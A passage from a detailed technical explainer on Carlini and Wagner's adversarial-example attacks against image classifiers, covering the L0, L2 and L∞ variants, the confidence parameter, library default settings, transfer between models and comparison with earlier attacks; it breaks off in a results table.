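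3. When the attack succeeds, save the adversarial example x + δ and compute the gradient g of f with respect to the pixels at that point.
4. Give each allowed pixel the score |gᵢ · δᵢ|. The gradient measures how much f falls per unit of change, and δᵢ is the size of the change, so their product estimates how much this pixel has contributed.
5. Freeze the pixel with the lowest score: return it to its original value and never change it again.
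6. Go back to step 2, but start gradient descent from the saved solution and not from the original image. This is a warm start. It saves most of the work, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly.
7. When the L2 attack fails at every c, return the last example saved.

Carlini and Wagner also tried ignoring the gradient and freezing the pixel with the smallest change. This is simpler, but the attack then changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

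#### The sign in the selection rule

The paper's rule is to freeze the pixel i = arg minᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ, which omits the absolute value used in step 4. Taken literally, this rule freezes the most useful pixel. The attack changes pixels to lower f, so gᵢ and δᵢ normally have opposite signs, and the pixel that has contributed most has the most negative product.

At the nearest L2 adversarial example for the four-pixel image, the products of the margin's gradient and the change are −1.164, −0.291, −0.073 and −0.073, which together account for the whole fall of 1.6 logits. The literal rule would freeze the first pixel. The L2 attack could still succeed by lowering the second pixel to 0 and the other two to 0.2. The literal rule would then freeze the second pixel, and the remaining two can lower the margin by only 1.0. The L2 attack would fail, and the L0 attack would return the previous example, with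 three changed pixels.

When it uses magnitudes, the attack freezes the third and fourth pixels, then the second, and finally lowers the first pixel to 0.1. Changing only one pixel is the best possible result.

The three-pixel answer also shows a weakness that remains when the sign is right. No pixel in that set can be dropped, because freezing any one of them keeps the target class from getting the highest score, but a smaller set exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner accept this and describe their result as a minimal set that may not be the minimum. This happens because the attack never unfreezes a pixel, even one it froze early, when many others could still replace it.

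The printed rule has another problem. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target class has the highest logit, so at an adversarial example beyond the boundary its gradient is zero and every pixel gets the same score. An implementation should instead use the gradient of the logit margin without the floor.

#### What the released code does

In *l0_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and freezes the pixels with the lowest scores, so he clearly meant magnitudes. But his code takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, with respect to w. Once the target leads by the 0.01 logits that the code requires, the misclassification term has zero gradient, and the score is 2δᵢ² times the slope of the tanh function.

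At the optimum of the L2 attack, the gradients of the distance term and the margin term cancel, so each pixel's change is proportional to the margin's gradient at that pixel. Ranking the pixels by δᵢ² therefore gives the same order as ranking them by |gᵢ · δᵢ|. On the four-pixel image, both give scores in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 : 1. The slope of tanh is a bigger concern because it is close to zero for pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. A pixel that the attack has changed from black to almost white therefore gets a low score, and the code may freeze it even if it contributes a great deal to the attack. Using the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels avoids this problem.

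The code also takes several shortcuts:

- It can freeze several pixels per round, up to 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, rounded up. That is nine when all 784 pixels of a digit have changed, and one when no more than 11 have. A pixel with a score above 0.01 ends the round early.
- It stops each L2 search as soon as the target wins and makes no attempt to shrink the change further.
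- It starts at c = 0.001, gives up at 2 million, and begins each round with the c that worked in the last one.

For colour images, the code sums the changes to a pixel's three colour values before taking the absolute value. If red rises by as much as blue falls and green stays the same, the sum is zero and the pixel appears unchanged.

#### Shrinking a set instead of growing one

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and changes more until the classifier outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels passes a limit. At each step it picks the pair of pixels that most raises the target's logit while lowering the sum of the other logits. It then sets both pixels to an extreme value, 0 or 255 on the 8-bit scale.

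JSMA picks its first pixels using gradients near the original image, where the target class still scores far below the leading class, and it cannot undo those choices if the pixels turn out to be of little use. Carlini and Wagner's attack already has a working adversarial example when it chooses the first pixel to exclude, and after each exclusion it adjusts all the remaining pixels together. It can also leave a pixel at an intermediate value. This matters little for the L0 distance, which doesn't depend on how much a pixel changes, but it means that the optimiser doesn't have to change a pixel more than necessary.

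The drawback of Carlini and Wagner's shrinking attack is that when a handful of changes is enough, it still has to rule out nearly every pixel in the image, while JSMA can finish after adding a few. But JSMA has to search over pairs of pixels. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ per step for an Inception v3 input, which makes JSMA impractical there.

### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they minimised c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly. This is because the distance term penalises only the largest change and ignores one that is almost as large.

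Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The misclassification term pushes both changes up with a strength of 0.4, and the distance term pushes the larger one down with a strength of 1. With a step size of 0.05, the larger change falls by 0.03 at each step and the other rises by 0.02:

| Step | First change | Second change | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
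| 2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The two pixels alternate as the one with the largest change, and after four steps the largest change has fallen by only 0.02. If the distance term had acted on both pixels at once, both changes would have fallen by 0.03 at every step. In a real image, hundreds of pixels may have changes close to the maximum, and each step would reduce one of these changes while the misclassification term increased the rest.

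Carlini and Wagner replace the maximum with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau), and then lower the threshold gradually.

1. Set τ = 1 and c to a very low value. No change can exceed 1, so the first round simply looks for any adversarial example.
2. Minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺. This penalises all changes that are too large at the same time, which prevents the oscillation.
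3. If the target doesn't win, double c and try again, up to a fixed limit.
4. If the target wins and every |δᵢ| is below τ, save the example, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2 with a warm start from the saved example.
5. If some change is still above τ, or c has reached its limit, stop and return the last example saved.

On the four-pixel image, the smallest possible L∞ distance is 0.2. The threshold τ starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 each round. With perfect optimisation, the attack succeeds at 0.206 and fails at the next value, 0.185, so its answer lies between 0.2 and 0.206. In general, the factor of 0.9 means the answer can be up to 11% too large even if every search is perfect. Reducing τ by less each round would narrow this gap but take more rounds, and it already takes 53 reductions to bring τ from 1 to below 1/256.

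The L∞ attack does not penalise changes below τ, so the penalty does not keep them small. An L∞ example can therefore have many pixels changed by nearly τ and a much larger L2 distance than necessary.

#### The missing absolute value

The paper prints the penalty as Σᵢ (δᵢ − τ)⁺ and the test for lowering the threshold as δᵢ < τ. Neither has an absolute value, so both restrict only increases in pixel values. In the four-pixel image, every useful change is a decrease. The attack could lower the first pixel by 0.4 without any penalty and still pass the test at every τ. The threshold would fall towards zero while the image stayed at an L∞ distance of 0.4. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, since Carlini and Wagner define the L∞ distance with absolute values.

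Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, a later implementation from Johns Hopkins University, does take the absolute value. It also saves rounds by lowering τ to the largest change, if that is already smaller than τ, before multiplying by 0.9. It averages the penalty over the pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner sum it, so on a 784-pixel image its c = 1 corresponds to c = 784 in their formula.

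Villalba's default early-stopping rule can end a search too soon. The program stops as soon as the target wins, even if some changes are still above τ. After a warm start, the target may win from the outset, so the search can end before it has reduced any of the changes. The test in step 4 is safer because it also requires every change to be below τ.

### Library defaults

Most people now run these attacks from a library, and the default settings vary widely. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, offers the L2 version with the same main settings as Carlini's code. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, also offers L2 but leaves the choice of c to the user. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* and ARES, another PyTorch library, also implement the L2 version.

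| Implementation | Distance | Values of c tried | Starting c | Steps per value | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, L2 code | L2 | 9 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Foolbox | L2 | 9 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| MindSpore | L2 | 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| ARES | L2 | 4 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Torchattacks | L2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Carlini, L0 code | L0 | doubling, below 2 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
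| Villalba | L∞ | doubling, below 2 million | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

(For L0 and L∞, the steps are for one value of c within one round, and the attack runs many rounds.)

With default settings, the L2 attack can take up to 90,000 gradient steps in Foolbox, 5,000 in MindSpore, 800 in ARES and 50 in Torchattacks. A researcher who reports only that they used "the C&W attack" therefore tells readers little about how thoroughly it searched.

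Torchattacks' default settings are especially weak. In 50 steps of about 0.01, w moves by roughly 0.5. That can take a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.73, but a black pixel that starts at w ≈ −7.60, as in Carlini's code, stays practically black. The attack also uses a single c, though no one value suits every image. According to the documentation, the default c rarely produces adversarial images and users should try a higher value "like 1", but 1 is already the default. This advice presumably dates from when the default was lower.

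Carlini's L2 code has an early-stopping option that ends a search when the objective stops improving. Foolbox has its own early-stopping option, which is on by default and is described as stopping the search once it finds an adversarial example. If that description is accurate, the attack skips the steps that would have brought the example closer to the original. Anyone measuring distance should switch the option off and check whether the result changes.

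The L0 and L∞ attacks have fewer implementations than the L2 attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has separate versions for all three distances in its *art.attacks.evasion* module, and AIML, a package of eight attacks, imports them from there. Foolbox has other attacks for L0 and L∞, but its only Carlini and Wagner attack is for L2.

A well-tested shared library prevents programming errors, but it can't make up for a search that is too short for the network under test. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes another such library, therefore claims too much when it says that high accuracy on a benchmark run with CleverHans reflects a robust model and not a weak implementation of the attack.

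A more basic mistake is to give probabilities to an attack that expects logits. The margin then becomes f₂, the difference between probabilities, which often failed in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. According to the README for Carlini's code, users should supply the network without its softmax. His L0 program also stops with an error if the outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

### Running time

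Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes on any one input. Rony and colleagues later needed 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, or about two minutes each, which is consistent with that report. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier with one image can easily spend that long.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier attacks, and about 10 times as long as the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Their L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster than the existing code, so it was still significantly faster than the original JSMA code.

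Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact times because their programs were not equally optimised. Their L2 code ran 10 to 100 times faster because it attacked hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, while their L0 and L∞ code handled one image at a time. Apart from this difference, warm starts made the L∞ attack nearly as fast as the L2 attack from a single starting point. Warm starts also brought the L0 attack close to that speed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it remained much slower on ImageNet, where it had 89,401 pixels to eliminate.

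The amount of computation matters more for adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples and have to make new ones as the network changes. Rony and colleagues considered the L2 attack impractical for this because it needs so many iterations. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image at each step, while the attack with its default settings computes up to 90,000 to produce one adversarial example.

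## Aiming at any class, and the results against earlier attacks

The target class t appears in the attack's objective only in the logit margin, max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ. To aim at another class, the attacker subtracts that class's logit instead and excludes it from the maximum, so the same program can try every wrong class. In *test_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) makes nine copies of an MNIST digit, pairs each with a different wrong class, and attacks all nine as one batch.

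Some of the earlier attacks did not aim at a particular class. The fast gradient sign method originally raised the loss on the correct class, without controlling which class the classifier would output instead. Carlini and Wagner made it targeted by lowering the loss on the target class t. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, doesn't let the attacker choose the class, because it always steps towards the nearest class boundary.

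Adding a third class to the four-pixel example shows why the target matters. The old target is A, and the true class leads the new class, B, by x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 0.8 logits. This lead is 1.2 at the start, so B is the network's second choice, ahead of A, which trails the true class by 1.6. But A is much nearer in L2 distance. The nearest image that the network assigns to A is still 0.341 away, while the nearest it assigns to B, (0.467, 0.2, 0.067, 0.067), is 0.683 away.

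Darkening all four pixels by 0.3 would make B's logit equal to the true class's at a distance of only 0.6, but A's logit would then be 0.8 higher than both. A targeted attack has to raise the target's logit above that of every other class, not just the original one, so the margin includes a maximum over the other classes.

### Best, average and worst case

Because the distance depends so much on the target, Carlini and Wagner report three figures:

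- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and keep the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Average case:** pick the target at random from the wrong classes.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and keep the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. In the toy example, the best case is 0.341, the worst is 0.683 and the average is 0.512.

The best case matters most to a defender who has to prevent every kind of error, because it estimates the distance to the nearest wrong class. A defence that doubled the average distance but left the best case unchanged would do nothing against an attacker who accepts any mistake. The average case applies to an attacker who wants a particular class, chosen without regard to how easy it is to reach. The worst case gives a distance within which the attacker can obtain any class. A small worst case therefore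 shows that the classifier is very weak, but a large one doesn't show that it is robust, since other classes may be much closer. If only one wrong class is dangerous, the defender should measure the distance to that class directly.

Estimating the best case with a single untargeted attack takes less computation, but according to Carlini and Wagner it is often less accurate than attacking each class and taking the closest result.

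The hardest target can also vary with the attack. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on MNIST, 1 and 7 were very hard to produce and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. A 1 may have been hard to produce because it has few bright pixels and their attack only brightened pixels. When Carlini and Wagner attacked one image of each digit, the most noticeable change was the one that turned a 7 into a 6.

#### Sampling the targets on ImageNet

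With 1,000 classes, targeting every wrong class would take 999 runs per image, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes at random to approximate the best and worst cases. The hardest of 100 random targets is on average only about the tenth hardest of the 999, so this procedure underestimates the worst case. It would overestimate the best case for the same reason. Their sample script draws only 10 targets, although a comment in the code gives the number as 100.

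The ImageNet results table uses different headings: "untargeted", "average case" and "least likely". The last is ambiguous. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, it means the class with the lowest predicted probability on the original image. Kurakin and his co-authors aimed at that class because ImageNet has many similar classes, and mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is not a very interesting error. Rony and colleagues, who followed the 2016 protocol, took "least likely" to mean the target with the worst attack result for each image, which fits the sampling procedure better. The two meanings can pick out different classes. In the toy example, the class with the lowest predicted probability is A, which is also the easiest to reach.

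### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks themselves, copying the design from the work on defensive distillation. The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate, close to the best at the time. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, while the best networks reached 95%.

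For the earlier attacks, Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the two gradient sign methods, and used the CleverHans version of JSMA. The gradient sign methods need a fixed ε, so they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class. They ran JSMA both with the gradients of the logits (JSMA-Z) and with the gradients of the probabilities (JSMA-F).

Each cell below gives the mean distance in the best, average and worst case, in that order. For ImageNet, the three values are for the untargeted, average and least likely cases. The success rate is 100% unless the table gives another, and the means include only successful attacks.

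| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 20 / 56 / 180 (98%) | 20 / 58 / 150 | not run |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 | not run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 / – / – | 0.85 / – / – | 0.91 / – / – |
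| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 | 0.004 / 0.01 (99%) / 0.03 (98%) |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) / none | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) / 0.34 (1%) | 0.004 / 0.064 (2%) / none |

Carlini and Wagner list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%, but they assumed this figure because the attack was too slow to run there.

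### What the distances show

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time, but an attack counts as successful if it produces the target class, however much it changes the image. Replacing the whole image with a real picture of the target class would usually succeed too. The distances are therefore more informative than the success rates. JSMA-F, for example, also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it changed two to ten times as many pixels.

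A perfect success rate at least shows that the search is working, and a short search may not achieve it. When Rony and colleagues limited the L2 attack to a single value of c and 100 steps, it reached the hardest target class for only 31.7% of MNIST images, even after they had tuned its settings for the shorter search.

#### L0: fewer pixels

The gain is clearest for L0. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels for an average target, compared with 45 and 56 for the two forms of JSMA. Papernot and colleagues had originally reported a mean of 32 pixels for JSMA, but on a different network and with a limit of 112 changed pixels. Their mean left out the 3% of attacks that hit the limit, which would presumably have needed the most changes.

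Papernot and colleagues found that people still read digits correctly below that limit, when JSMA had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784). JSMA-Z needed to change 180 pixels for its hardest targets, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change 33.

The ImageNet figures for L0 vary far more with the target. An untargeted attack changed 48 pixels on average, while an attack aimed at the least likely class changed 5,200, over 100 times as many. ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels as MNIST digits, and the fraction changed was smaller than on MNIST for untargeted attacks (0.05%) and average targets (0.5%). For the least likely class it was 5.8%, compared with 4.2% in MNIST's worst case, so Carlini and Wagner's statement that the fraction is smaller on ImageNet doesn't hold for every target.

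#### L2: one rival

For L2, the only earlier attack in the table is DeepFool. It is untargeted, so it can be compared only with the best case, where the distances on MNIST were 1.36 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. The average and worst cases have no comparison. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack could have provided one, since it accepts a target, but Carlini and Wagner did not include it.

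Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 attacks need 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. In their table, the improvement over the better earlier attack in each column ranges from about 1.6 to 6 times. The factor of 10 appears only against JSMA-F on CIFAR-10, where JSMA-Z did better than JSMA-F.

The large advantage over DeepFool on CIFAR-10, 0.17 against 0.85, probably owes a lot to a weak version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with the same network designs and a DeepFool implementation from Foolbox. These are the mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks in their run and for the best case (untargeted, on ImageNet) in 2016:

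| | Carlini and Wagner's attack, 2016 | The same attack, 2018 | DeepFool, 2016 | DeepFool, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.11 | 1.97 (75.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.154 | 0.85 | 0.180 (99.7%) |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.469 | 0.91 | 0.380 (98.5%) |

The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack hold up well on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In later tests, DeepFool's distance on CIFAR-10 was almost four-fifths smaller, and on ImageNet DeepFool found closer examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. The CIFAR-10 networks were not identical (the later one was 85.5% accurate), but that can hardly explain such a large difference, and both groups attacked a pre-trained Inception v3 on ImageNet. DeepFool's mean distance on MNIST makes it look better than it was, because it failed on a quarter of the images.

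The best-case figures for CIFAR-10 also need a correction. Carlini and Wagner note that an image the network already misclassifies needs no change in the best case. At 80% accuracy, about 200 of the 1,000 images would have a distance of zero. If the reported mean L2 distance of 0.17 includes those zeros, the mean for the remaining images is about 0.21. The ImageNet test avoids this problem because it starts from correctly classified photographs.

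#### L∞: little gain over the iterative method

The L∞ results are much closer. For an average MNIST target, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean distance of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the iterative gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.013 and 0.014. The difference was large only for targeted attacks on ImageNet, where the figures for the least likely class were 0.01 and 0.03, and the iterative method failed on 2% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about 10 times as long, so someone testing a small undefended network under L∞ would have lost little by using the iterative method.

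In the best case on CIFAR-10, the iterative method was better than the new attack, with a mean of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the claim in Carlini and Wagner's abstract that their attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. The new attack lowers its threshold τ in coarse steps, which could account for a gap of up to 11%, but the gap here is 18%.

The plain fast gradient sign method did badly whenever it had to reach a chosen class. The method takes a single step, so if the target class's region doesn't lie in that direction, a larger ε won't help. On MNIST, it never reached the hardest target class.

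### Changing only the lowest bit

On ImageNet, all three L∞ attacks had an untargeted mean distortion of 0.004. This is about one level of an 8-bit image, the smallest valid change. Because all three attacks reached this limit, the figures can't show which one searches better.

Carlini and Wagner write that their ImageNet results show they can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change that nobody could see. Their table doesn't support this as a general claim. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one level, but the mean L∞ distance was 0.006 for an average target and 0.01 for the least likely class, or about 1.5 and 2.5 levels. They make a narrower claim in the introduction, where they call the result "one extreme example" and say only that the network misclassifies the images, which fits the untargeted mean.

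Flipping a value's lowest bit is more restrictive than changing the value by one level. An attacker who may alter only the lowest bit can move each value in one direction, up if the value is even and down if it is odd. For example, flipping the lowest bit of 4 (100 in binary) gives 5 (101), but going down to 3 (011) changes all three bits. An L∞ distance of one level therefore doesn't show that lowest-bit changes would work.

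The changes to ImageNet images are tiny. The mean L2 distance for an average target is 0.96, and if a change of that size were spread evenly across the image, rounding the pixel values would erase it. Carlini and Wagner say that their attacks do better as the task becomes harder, but they warn against comparing results directly between networks.

### Starting from a black or white image

A targeted attack can start from any image, including one with no digit in it. Papernot and colleagues had run JSMA on an entirely black image, once for each target digit, and the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable as those digits. This might suggest that the network had learned the shapes of those digits, and that an attacker would have to draw something like a 3 to make the network classify an image as a 3.

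Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment under all three distances and also tried an entirely white image. Before any changes, the network classified the black image as a 1 and the white image as an 8. From the black image, Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached every class without producing a recognisable digit, so the network did not need a digit's shape to classify an image as that digit. They judged the images by eye and used a different network from Papernot and colleagues, so the comparison is informal. But it suggests that the recognisable digits came from JSMA's search method, which turned pixels fully on and could not undo a choice.

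## Setting the confidence, and transfer between models

With the loss f₆, an attack succeeds as soon as the target class wins, however narrowly. The resulting image lies almost on the class boundary, so a small difference in the network can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore let the attacker set a confidence κ, the lead in logits that the target must have over every other class:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

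While the target class's logit leads the largest other logit by less than κ, f equals the largest other logit minus the target's, and gradient descent lowers it. Once the lead reaches κ, f stays at −κ, so a bigger lead doesn't reduce the loss further. With κ = 0 the loss is f₆ and the attack produces low-confidence adversarial examples, while a larger κ produces high-confidence ones.

Without a cut-off, the margin would keep falling as the target's lead grew, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* points out that an attacker looking for a nearby image doesn't want this. On the four-pixel image with c = 1 and no cut-off, the optimum is an entirely black image at an L2 distance of 1. With the cut-off at κ = 0, the optimum is at a distance of 0.341.

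An implementation also has to count an image as a success only if the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. If it instead saves the closest image that the network assigns to the target class, it will return a low-confidence example at any κ.

### The four-pixel image with κ = 0.8

The true class starts 1.6 logits ahead, so the attacker now has to lower the weighted sum of the pixels by 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4.

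| Distance | κ = 0 | κ = 0.8 | Nearest image at κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5) |
| L2 | 0.341 | 0.512 | (0.064, 0.282, 0.391, 0.391) |
| L∞ | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |

The L2 and L∞ distances grow by half, as does the required fall in the sum. The smallest c that works also grows by half, from 0.145 to 0.218. Under L0, changing one pixel is no longer enough, because lowering x₁ all the way to 0 reduces the sum by only 2. A second pixel has to make up the remaining 0.4.

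The largest lead any legal image can give the target is 2.4, when all four pixels are black. An attack with κ = 3 therefore always fails, even though the nearest adversarial example has not changed.

### What κ measures

κ is not a probability. With two classes, a lead of 0.8 logits gives the target a probability of 69%, but with ten classes it can be as low as 20%, if the other nine tie. At a lead of 10 the probability is above 99.9% in either case. Raising κ from 10 to 20 then hardly changes the probability, though it may take a much larger change to the image.

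The effect of κ depends on the scale of the logits, so κ is not a distance. If all the logits of the four-pixel classifier were 100 times larger, κ = 0.8 would increase the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example only from 0.341 to 0.343, and the attacker would need κ = 80 to reach the 0.512 that κ = 0.8 gives at the original scale. The logits of real networks can differ in scale by almost this much. Carlini and Wagner report that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) is 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

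Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). At κ = 40, the L2 attack almost never succeeded against one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160. That success rate would have made the network look very robust, but it was among the most vulnerable of the 18 when judged by distortion. They concluded that the success rate at a fixed large κ doesn't measure robustness, because the range of the logits differs from network to network.

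### Why a larger lead helps an example transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and also fools another. Untargeted transfer requires only that the second model misclassify the image, while targeted transfer requires it to choose the same wrong class as the first.

Suppose a second four-pixel classifier has slightly different weights, so that its true class leads the target by

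3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.4

logits. This lead also starts at 1.6. The nearest L2 example for the first classifier reduces it to 0.145, so that example doesn't transfer. The example with κ = 0.8 does, and the target wins by 0.58. Any κ above 0.16 would have been enough.

This works because the two classifiers' gradients point in similar directions. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives three factors that affect transfer in general: this gradient alignment, the size of the second model's gradients, and the variability of the loss that the attacker optimises. If the source model (the one used to make the examples) has a very irregular loss, the search can settle in a dip that disappears when the same kind of model is trained on other data. Simpler models therefore tend to be better sources.

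In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found some direct evidence that the boundaries of different models lie close together, in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the distance from an image to a model's boundary was on average larger than the gap between two models' boundaries in the same direction. An attacker who overshoots the first boundary by more than that gap will often cross the second one too.

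### The 2016 experiment

Carlini and Wagner tested the idea on two MNIST networks of the same design, each trained on half of the training data. They made adversarial examples on one network, with κ between 0 and 40, and ran them on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%.

The experiment tested transfer between networks with the same architecture but different training data. The *Adversarial Examples* review ranks this as the easiest of three levels of transfer; the other two are between architectures and between tasks. Carlini and Wagner reported the transfer rate at each κ but not the distortion, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the images had to change as κ increased. The value κ = 20 applies to those networks and their logits, and isn't a standard setting for others.

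### Must a robust defence stop transfer?

Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence must prevent adversarial examples from transferring to the defended model. Otherwise an attacker could make examples on a model that is easier to attack and use them against the defended one. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence should attack it directly with a strong attack, and should also show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model fail to transfer to it.

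The argument holds as long as it takes distance into account. A transferred example that fools the defended model gives an upper bound on its robustness, as a direct attack does, but usually a looser one. In the toy case, the transferred example must be at least 0.375 away, while the second classifier's own nearest adversarial example is at 0.358. If κ is so large that a person would also read the image as the target class, we can't conclude anything about the defence from the transfer.

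But a defence that stops transfer may still not be robust. Take a third classifier, whose true class leads by

x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + 1.1

logits, again 1.6 at the start. Its weights are at right angles to the first classifier's, so the L2 example with κ = 0.8 leaves this lead unchanged. Even the all-black image, which gives the largest possible κ, leaves the true class ahead by 1.1. Yet a direct attack succeeds at a distance of 0.32, which makes this classifier less robust than the first. Tramèr and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory: it may be possible to defend a model against transferred examples while it remains vulnerable to direct attacks.

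The transfer test is most useful when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defender rounds each logit of the first classifier to a whole number. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a direct attack never changes the original image. But rounding moves each logit by at most 0.5, so a logit that leads the others by more than 1 still leads after rounding. An attacker can therefore attack an unrounded copy with κ set slightly above 1 and get an adversarial example, at a distance of about 0.55, that also fools the rounded classifier.

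*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* argues instead that if a white-box attack fails, a black-box attack (one without access to the model's parameters) will fail too, because the black-box attacker knows less. This is true of the best possible white-box attacker, who could also use the black-box method, but a particular gradient attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds, as the rounded classifier shows. Carlini and Wagner had themselves proposed the transfer test for defences that completely block gradients, and they used it as a second way of breaking defensive distillation.

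### Compared with attacks built for transfer

Su and colleagues tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 ImageNet networks, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack transferred worst of the four attacks they compared. The fast gradient sign method did best in untargeted transfer, followed by its iterative version and then by the attack of Chen and colleagues, which adds an L1 penalty. Raising κ, which pushes an image further past the boundary, helped the L2 attack only slightly and made it fail more often on the source network. These results are much less encouraging than a 2020 survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, which suggests that an image far enough past the boundary would almost certainly transfer.

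This comparison favours the gradient sign methods, because the attacks did not make changes of equal size. In one setting, the iterative method could change every colour value by up to 0.3. On an Inception v3 input, that allows an L2 distance of up to about 155, while the L2 attack needed a mean of 0.96 for random targets at κ = 0 in 2016. At least in the comparisons they describe in detail, Su and colleagues also counted examples that had failed on the source network, which puts attacks with a high κ at a disadvantage. Their ranking therefore applies to the attacks as they ran them, and may not hold at equal distortion.

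Still, a thorough search may make adversarial examples transfer less well. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) raised the number of iterations in the iterative gradient sign method from 1 to 10, keeping the maximum change per value fixed. The attack became less successful against other networks, apparently because it overfitted the source network. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over past steps, largely prevented this. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack runs for thousands of steps, so it may well overfit in the same way.

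Later attacks transfer far better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, allowing each value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. They did not include Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The closest relatives are two targeted attacks: Logit, which simply raises the target's logit, and Logit Margin, which includes a version that rescales the logits by the gap between the top two. These are some of the success rates for examples made on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network:

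| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | untargeted | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
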